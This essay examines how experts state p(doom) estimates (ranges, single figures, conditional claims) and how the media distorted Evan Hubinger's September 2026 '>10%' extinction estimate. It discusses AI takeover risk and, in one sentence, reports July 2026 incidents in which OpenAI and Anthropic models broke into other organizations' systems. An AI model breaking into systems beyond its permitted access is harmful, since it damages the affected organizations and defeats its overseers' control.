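Holden Karnofsky, who formerly ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and the AI researcher Jan Leike both appear in lists of p(doom) values with the range 10–90%. Karnofsky's range comes from an August 2022 essay about what would happen if transformative AI arrived very soon. He wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%. A reader who sees only "10–90%" doesn't learn that the range assumes this scenario, or that Karnofsky was refusing to be confident either way and objecting to other people's confidence.

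Leike gave a range of 10–90% in July 2023. By itself, this could mean the same as Karnofsky's range, or it could mean that Leike found some models of the future plausible in which the risk is 10% and others in which it is 90%. A reader might even take it for the spread of opinion among experts, which is different because each expert in a divided field may be quite sure of their own figure.

The difference between these meanings matters when someone has to act on a range. Suppose a person gives equal weight to two models of AI risk, one that implies a 1% chance of catastrophe and one that implies 40%. For a decision made today, their probability is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 40% = 20.5%, and they should act the same way as someone with a single model that implies 20.5%.

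New evidence would affect the two people differently. Suppose AI systems have an 80% chance of failing a safety test if the 40% model is right, but only a 20% chance if the 1% model is right. After a failure, the first person's weight on the 40% model rises from 50% to 80%, and their probability of catastrophe rises from 20.5% to 32.2%. After a pass, their probability of catastrophe falls to 8.8%. Unlike the single figure of 20.5%, the range of 1–40% shows how far the estimate could move, and therefore why the test is worth running.

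But a range alone doesn't show how much weight each end deserves. This person could give the same range of 1–40% before the test, after a failure and after a pass, even though the figure they should act on would be 20.5%, 32.2% and 8.8% respectively. Readers who take the midpoint would be right only before the test. A speaker can prevent this mistake by giving the overall figure along with the range.

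Readers may also remember only one end of a range. A commenter on Carlsmith's draft report worried that people anchor on the lowest number. The commenter cited a 2017 summary by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, which put the risk of a severe, even existential, AI catastrophe within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. The commenter believed, based on private correspondence with researchers, that most specialists put the risk above 10%. If so, even readers who remembered the top of the range would have underestimated how concerned specialists were.

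Some speakers avoid ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will cause people to trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether it does in 2020, in five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one experiment on the BBC News website. People read facts and figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of their uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

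This is good evidence against replacing a range with a phrase such as "there is some uncertainty". It is weaker evidence about p(doom), because the participants read about measured quantities, and nobody has measured the risk of extinction. Readers who accept a margin of error on an unemployment figure may react differently to a range of 10–90%.

### Single figures

A single figure is the easiest form to remember and repeat, but it doesn't show how the speaker reached it. Yoshua Bengio's 20% combined several estimates, including a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a greater than 50% chance that AI would then be turned against humanity on a large scale, either by itself or by humans. Multiplying those two gives more than 25%, so another estimate, perhaps the chance of fending off such an attack, must have lowered the total.

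Publishing the inputs lets readers replace the ones they disagree with. Bengio gave his in July 2023, and a reader in late 2026 may think human-level AI within the decade is 90% likely. If Bengio multiplied his inputs, changing only that one raises his overall estimate from 20% to 36%.

In June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton said that his own judgment put the risk above 50%, but that he gave 10–20% after allowing for the views of others who were less worried. Scribner reports that he gave 10–20% again on CNN in 2026. The higher figure better reflects what Hinton makes of the arguments, but the lower one is a better guide to how he would act.

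The public needs to know whether an expert's probability is their own estimate or one adjusted toward other experts' views, because deferring to others can make a divided field look united. Suppose three experts' own estimates are 60%, 10% and 5%. If each defers to the average, all three report 25%, and an observer sees a consensus that doesn't exist and can't learn that one expert has found a reason for alarm that the other two have missed or rejected.

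Anyone who summarizes a group's estimates in one figure faces a similar choice. The AI Impacts survey found a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. Ten researchers would produce exactly those figures if nine said 5% and one said 99%. The median is better for describing what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is better for someone who gives every respondent's view equal weight and has to act on the result, for the same reason that the person with two models should act on 20.5%.

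The mathematician Timothy Gowers opens *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) without giving a figure, a range or a conditional claim. He says he is far too uncertain to try to persuade anyone of a particular position. He does define the event, using "x-risk" only for extinction caused by AI, although the term usually covers any existential catastrophe.

He still finds uses for numbers. He asks whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years and made no big effort to reduce it. He also points out that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Someone who can't say whether the risk is 2% or 40% can still use that calculation, because it depends only on the size of the reduction. But estimating how much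 the mathematicians' work would reduce the risk may be just as hard.

### One statement in each form

The analyst with the 11%, 19%, 25% and 5% could put the same beliefs to the public in any of the three forms.

The analyst could give a single figure by saying, "I think there is about an 11% chance that people build superintelligence within the next ten years and that it causes human extinction." This names the event and the period, and it would lose less meaning than the alternatives if shortened to a headline. But it leaves out the analyst's belief that policy could make a large difference, and it will be out of date as soon as a strict policy passes or fails.

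To give a range, the analyst would say, "I put that chance at between 3% and 15%, depending on whether governments adopt a strict policy, and at about 11% overall." The analyst gets the two ends by multiplying the 5% and the 25% by the 60% chance of superintelligence. Because the analyst explains why the ends differ, nobody should mistake the range for a disagreement among experts or a refusal to commit. But the range is harder to remember, and a hostile or hurried reader can quote whichever end suits them.

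A conditional claim could be: "If people build superintelligence within ten years under present policy, I think there is a 25% chance that it causes human extinction. Under a strict policy, I think the chance is 5%." This version is the most useful for anyone who has a say in the policy, and people who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive can still discuss it. But it leaves out how likely the analyst thinks superintelligence is. If someone shortens it to "expert sees 25% chance of extinction", the public will hear a figure more than twice the analyst's p(doom).

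## How audiences hear the number

After a speaker publishes a figure, other people decide how to repeat it. In September 2026, ten words by Evan Hubinger reached millions of people within two days, often through other people's paraphrases.

### What the researchers wrote

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that improves itself. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...".

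Hubinger replied that evening. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as agreeing with Coxon and adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence aligned with human aims and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes a further post, in which Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

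Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, joined in. He wrote that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones.

| Researcher | Event | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI "could kill us all" | none given | by the end of the decade |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | above 10% | the next decade |
| Marks | Human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | none given | "could happen in the next few years" |

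Hubinger specified an event and a time period but no condition. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he credits Hubinger with at least being clear about the event.

Hubinger's sentence was still ambiguous. The "it" refers back to "AI could kill all humans", so a literal reader might take 10% as the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which is a weaker claim than that it does so. Hubinger almost certainly meant the stronger claim, and writing "will" instead of "could" would have made that clear. The same ambiguity appears in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) and in the BBC's opening sentence, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reproduces.

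### How the wording changed

CBS and the BBC kept Hubinger's "more than 10%", but the local news site SFist dropped "more than" in its headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026). Hubinger had given a lower limit, which would fit a private estimate of 11% or 60%, and the headline turned it into a point estimate. It also changed "I personally think" to "there's", which made an opinion look more like a measurement. Scribner erred in the other direction by writing that the researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance", which would be just as true of a chance of one in a billion.

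The period also changed, mostly because people merged the two men's posts. Chen's (2026) report for Auton AI News, a small site, was headlined *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, which combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's name and deadline. Leong's (2026) piece for HotHardware, *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, instead attached Hubinger's ten-year period to Coxon's warning. The line under the headline of The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) changed "the next decade" to "the decade". The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* was unusual in pointing out that Hubinger's forecast covered a longer period than Coxon's warning.

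If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years from September 2026, only about 4 percentage points of it would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly, but he never said how much of it falls before 2031, so "10% by 2030" adds a claim he didn't make.

Maxwell's opening sentence also added a condition, saying there was a 10% chance of AI killing everyone "without proper safeguards". People usually drop conditions when they repeat a figure, but here the reporter added one. The condition makes the estimate more comforting. For example, someone who thinks the risk is 10% without safeguards and zero with them, and that there is an even chance they arrive in time, would put the overall risk at 5%. Hubinger attached no condition, so his figure should already account for whatever safeguards he expects.

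Even the event became vague in one report. The Washington Times (2026) wrote that Hubinger considered "such changes" more than 10% plausible.

Chen and Maxwell both quoted Hubinger's sentence correctly further down, much as the conflicting 2023 articles about Paul Christiano had quoted both of his figures. The errors were in the headlines and first lines, where they do the most damage because many people read nothing else.

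Hubinger's statement that present models pose little risk appeared in the BBC's second sentence and Maxwell's first, but Chen left it out. Chen wrote that two incidents from July 2026, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organizations' systems, gave the warnings "concrete grounding". A reader of Chen's article could easily conclude that the 10% was about the chatbots already in use.

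### An alarm, an advertisement or a threat

PBS reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Fortune (2026) counted over 150 million views two days after he resigned. Audiences disagreed about what the researchers were doing by posting.

Many people heard the kind of safety warning an engineer might give. Axios compared Hubinger to a head of safety at Boeing who tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Within a lab, Axios explained, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. People outside the lab know such figures from planes, drugs and reactors, for which 10% would be intolerable. The comparison is fair in one respect, because Hubinger was also talking about a future generation, not the current one. But Boeing's safety chief would have crash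 records and test results to calculate from.

Others heard marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, told the BBC that some of it could be "PR and marketing", according to GDN Online. She then said that she would plead with investors not to put money into a company with such values, which suggests that it was ineffective as marketing. Coxon's answer, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), was that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, so he gained nothing from a higher valuation. Hubinger can't give that answer because he still works there, but saying publicly that his employer has no plan for its central problem would be unlikely to help sell its shares.

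The computer scientist and author Cal Newport heard a threat, and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. What a researcher meant as a forecast can sound like a threat when the researcher's company is building the technology that might kill people, while an outside scientist can give the same figure without this problem.

Politicians treated the figure as a reason to act. On September 9, Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the UK Treasury, wrote to the British prime minister and the heads of the UN and the OECD calling for an AI treaty. Jones cited Hubinger's comments, according to a Sky News report carried by Gaydio.

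It is hard to say how much of this the number caused. A warning can spread without a percentage, since Coxon's claim, which gave no probability, had many times the views of Hubinger's post, which had passed 10 million when GDN Online reported on it. According to Axios, Hubinger's reply made the story much bigger, but it combined a number with a senior job title and the admission that there was no plan, and nobody can separate the effects of the three.

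Whether a figure sounds high also depends on what the listener compares it with. When Lina Khan gave 15% in 2023, she presented it as an optimist's view. It was optimistic to people in the technology industry who had been hearing 50%, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was far too high to be called that. Someone who has never heard of p(doom) may compare it with Russian roulette, where one bullet in six chambers gives about a 17% chance of death.

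### A figure from an expert implies a method

Narayanan and Kapoor object to these estimates because neither past cases nor a theory supports them. A related objection is that listeners assume the estimates come from an established procedure, because most probabilities they hear from experts do.

Six days after Hubinger's post, the software engineer Jake Gold argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) that most people who hear "10%" from someone with the title of alignment science lead will take it for an expert estimate. Epidemiologists in the COVID pandemic had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology to work from, whereas nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold also complains that Hubinger finished college in 2019 and that neither Hubinger nor Coxon has ten years of professional experience.

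The complaint about experience is weak, because more experience doesn't produce a better method. Geoffrey Hinton has worked on neural networks for about half a century, yet he told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Gold also goes too far in saying that the number has no evidence behind it, because Hubinger named two reasons for concern, the lack of a plan and the speed of self-improvement. Gold's objection still holds in part, because those reasons don't show why the figure should be above 10% instead of 2%.

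Dean Valentine raised the same objection from inside the culture that uses these numbers, in a November 2026 LessWrong post titled *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026). Valentine explains that among the forum's readers, "a 20% chance that AI kills everyone" means something close to "unlikely but far from impossible", while the wider public is used to rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls. Suppose a financial adviser tells a client that their portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust, and later admits to having guessed. Even if the adviser sincerely believed the figure at the time, the client would be angry because they had relied on a calculation that the adviser never made.

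This answers the usual defense that a probability merely reports the speaker's state of mind. That may be all the speaker intends, but a speaker who knows that listeners will assume a calculation, and says nothing to correct them, shares the blame for the misunderstanding. The adviser is more at fault than Hubinger, though, because clients pay advisers to calculate, while Hubinger wrote "I personally think". In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) stressed that the estimate was personal, but she also overstated Hubinger's position by writing "a serving executive", which gave the figure more of the company's authority.

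Valentine offers four remedies and admits that none is very good.

The most complete way to qualify a number is to explain that there are no good models, that researchers disagree about basic assumptions, and that the speaker would say 20% if forced to choose. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gave a heavily qualified 20% in November 2026, whereas Hubinger's estimate came with a single qualifying word. Qualifying the figure is more honest, but Valentine warns that reporters rarely quote the explanation. The September coverage only partly supports this. Headlines dropped "personally", but the BBC did report "low", which came from a separate post. Reporters may be more willing to keep a qualification that is newsworthy in itself.

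Instead of a number, speakers can use words such as "a small but serious chance". This doesn't suggest that they calculated the risk, but it has the vagueness that troubled Sherman Kent.

A third option is to quote a survey of researchers, which Valentine recommends as factually correct even though it isn't the speaker's own answer. He doesn't mention that the researchers who answered the survey were guessing too, and that a median of several thousand guesses looks even more like the product of a method. Quoting a survey can also mislead the public about what the speaker believes. If Hubinger had quoted the 5% median from the AI Impacts survey, he would have given a number less than half his own estimate.

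Finally, the speaker can refuse to give a figure and say that the risk is far too high. Valentine objects that this conveys hardly anything. But it does tell listeners what the speaker wants done, which for a politician may be more useful than a figure.

### The charge of cultishness

Some critics think the public learns less about AI from the number than about the group that uses it. They see having a p(doom) as a badge of membership, which newcomers earn through exercises like the workshop icebreaker that Gary Marcus described. Ben Recht has used the phrase "millenarian death cult". Millenarian groups expect the present world to end soon and a transformed one to follow. Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority, and the philosopher Émile Torres, who once belonged to the movement, calls it a quasi-religious worldview. In a 2024 paper with the computer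 scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres argued that the hope of an AI utopia and the fear of an AI apocalypse come from the same family of ideologies.

Lambert, who isn't hostile to AI safety work, reports a similar impression. He says that he and his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic find that people at the labs, especially Anthropic, operate with "a religious energy", and he expects this to distort their forecasts.

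The most careful version comes from *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), in which Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They found that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforced each other. The forums and career advisers that bring people into the field also teach them which questions matter, and some of those people go on to write the forecasts and judge the prizes.

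The study affects how much weight agreement within the group deserves, but it doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. A group with odd rituals can be right, and its critics would still have to answer its arguments. However, if twenty researchers learned to think about the risk from the same forum, their similar figures are much weaker evidence than twenty independent ones. Marks' remark that senior staff worry more has the same weakness. Those staff may know more, or they may have spent longer among people who worry, or the people who worry most may be the ones who stay and get promoted.

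Defenders also point out that people outside the group give figures, as Khan and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did. This shows that people can give a figure without joining the group, but it is less helpful to people who defend high numbers, because the superforecasters' median estimate was far below the AI experts'.

### Does it distract from present harms?

Amanda Shendruk, who objected to the scientific sound of Hubinger's 10%, also argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. A commenter under Slashdot's copy of the BBC story accused the industry of wanting people to discuss "the imaginary risks of skynet" instead of their rising power and water bills.

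*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or as a benefit. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about the immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

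That is strong evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that people have a fixed amount of worry and one fear displaces another. Axios also noted that Americans had soured on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers long before extinction entered the mainstream, and there is no obvious reason why those concerns should now fade. But the experiments measured what individuals felt shortly after reading a few headlines. Legislators have limited time and funders have limited money, so a superintelligence bill may still draw both away from work on biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi didn't test that, and critics who care mainly about politicians' priorities can reasonably keep their objection.

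### What nobody has tested

Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of story, not the size of the risk. No published experiment seems to have compared the reactions of groups told that an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 10% or 50%. No one seems to have tested a single figure for AI risk against a range and a conditional claim, either. View counts measure only how many times Hubinger's post appeared on a screen, and no poll since September appears to have asked people what they took ">10%" to mean.

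Such an experiment wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could show people the same estimate as "more than 10%", as "10–25%" and as "25% if anyone builds superintelligence", then ask what the speaker believes and how the speaker arrived at it. They could ask again a week later to see which parts people remember. The follow-up matters most for conditional claims, because people easily drop the condition.

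Studies of other risks suggest that small changes in wording can greatly affect how people respond. In 2000, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked forensic clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When they described patients like him as having a 20% chance of committing violence, 21% of the clinicians refused to discharge him. When they wrote that 20 out of every 100 such patients would commit violence, 41% refused. The second wording probably made the clinicians picture violent people instead of a small number. If the public reacts the same way, a reporter who turns "10%" into "one in ten", as several did in September, may make the number more frightening without changing its value.
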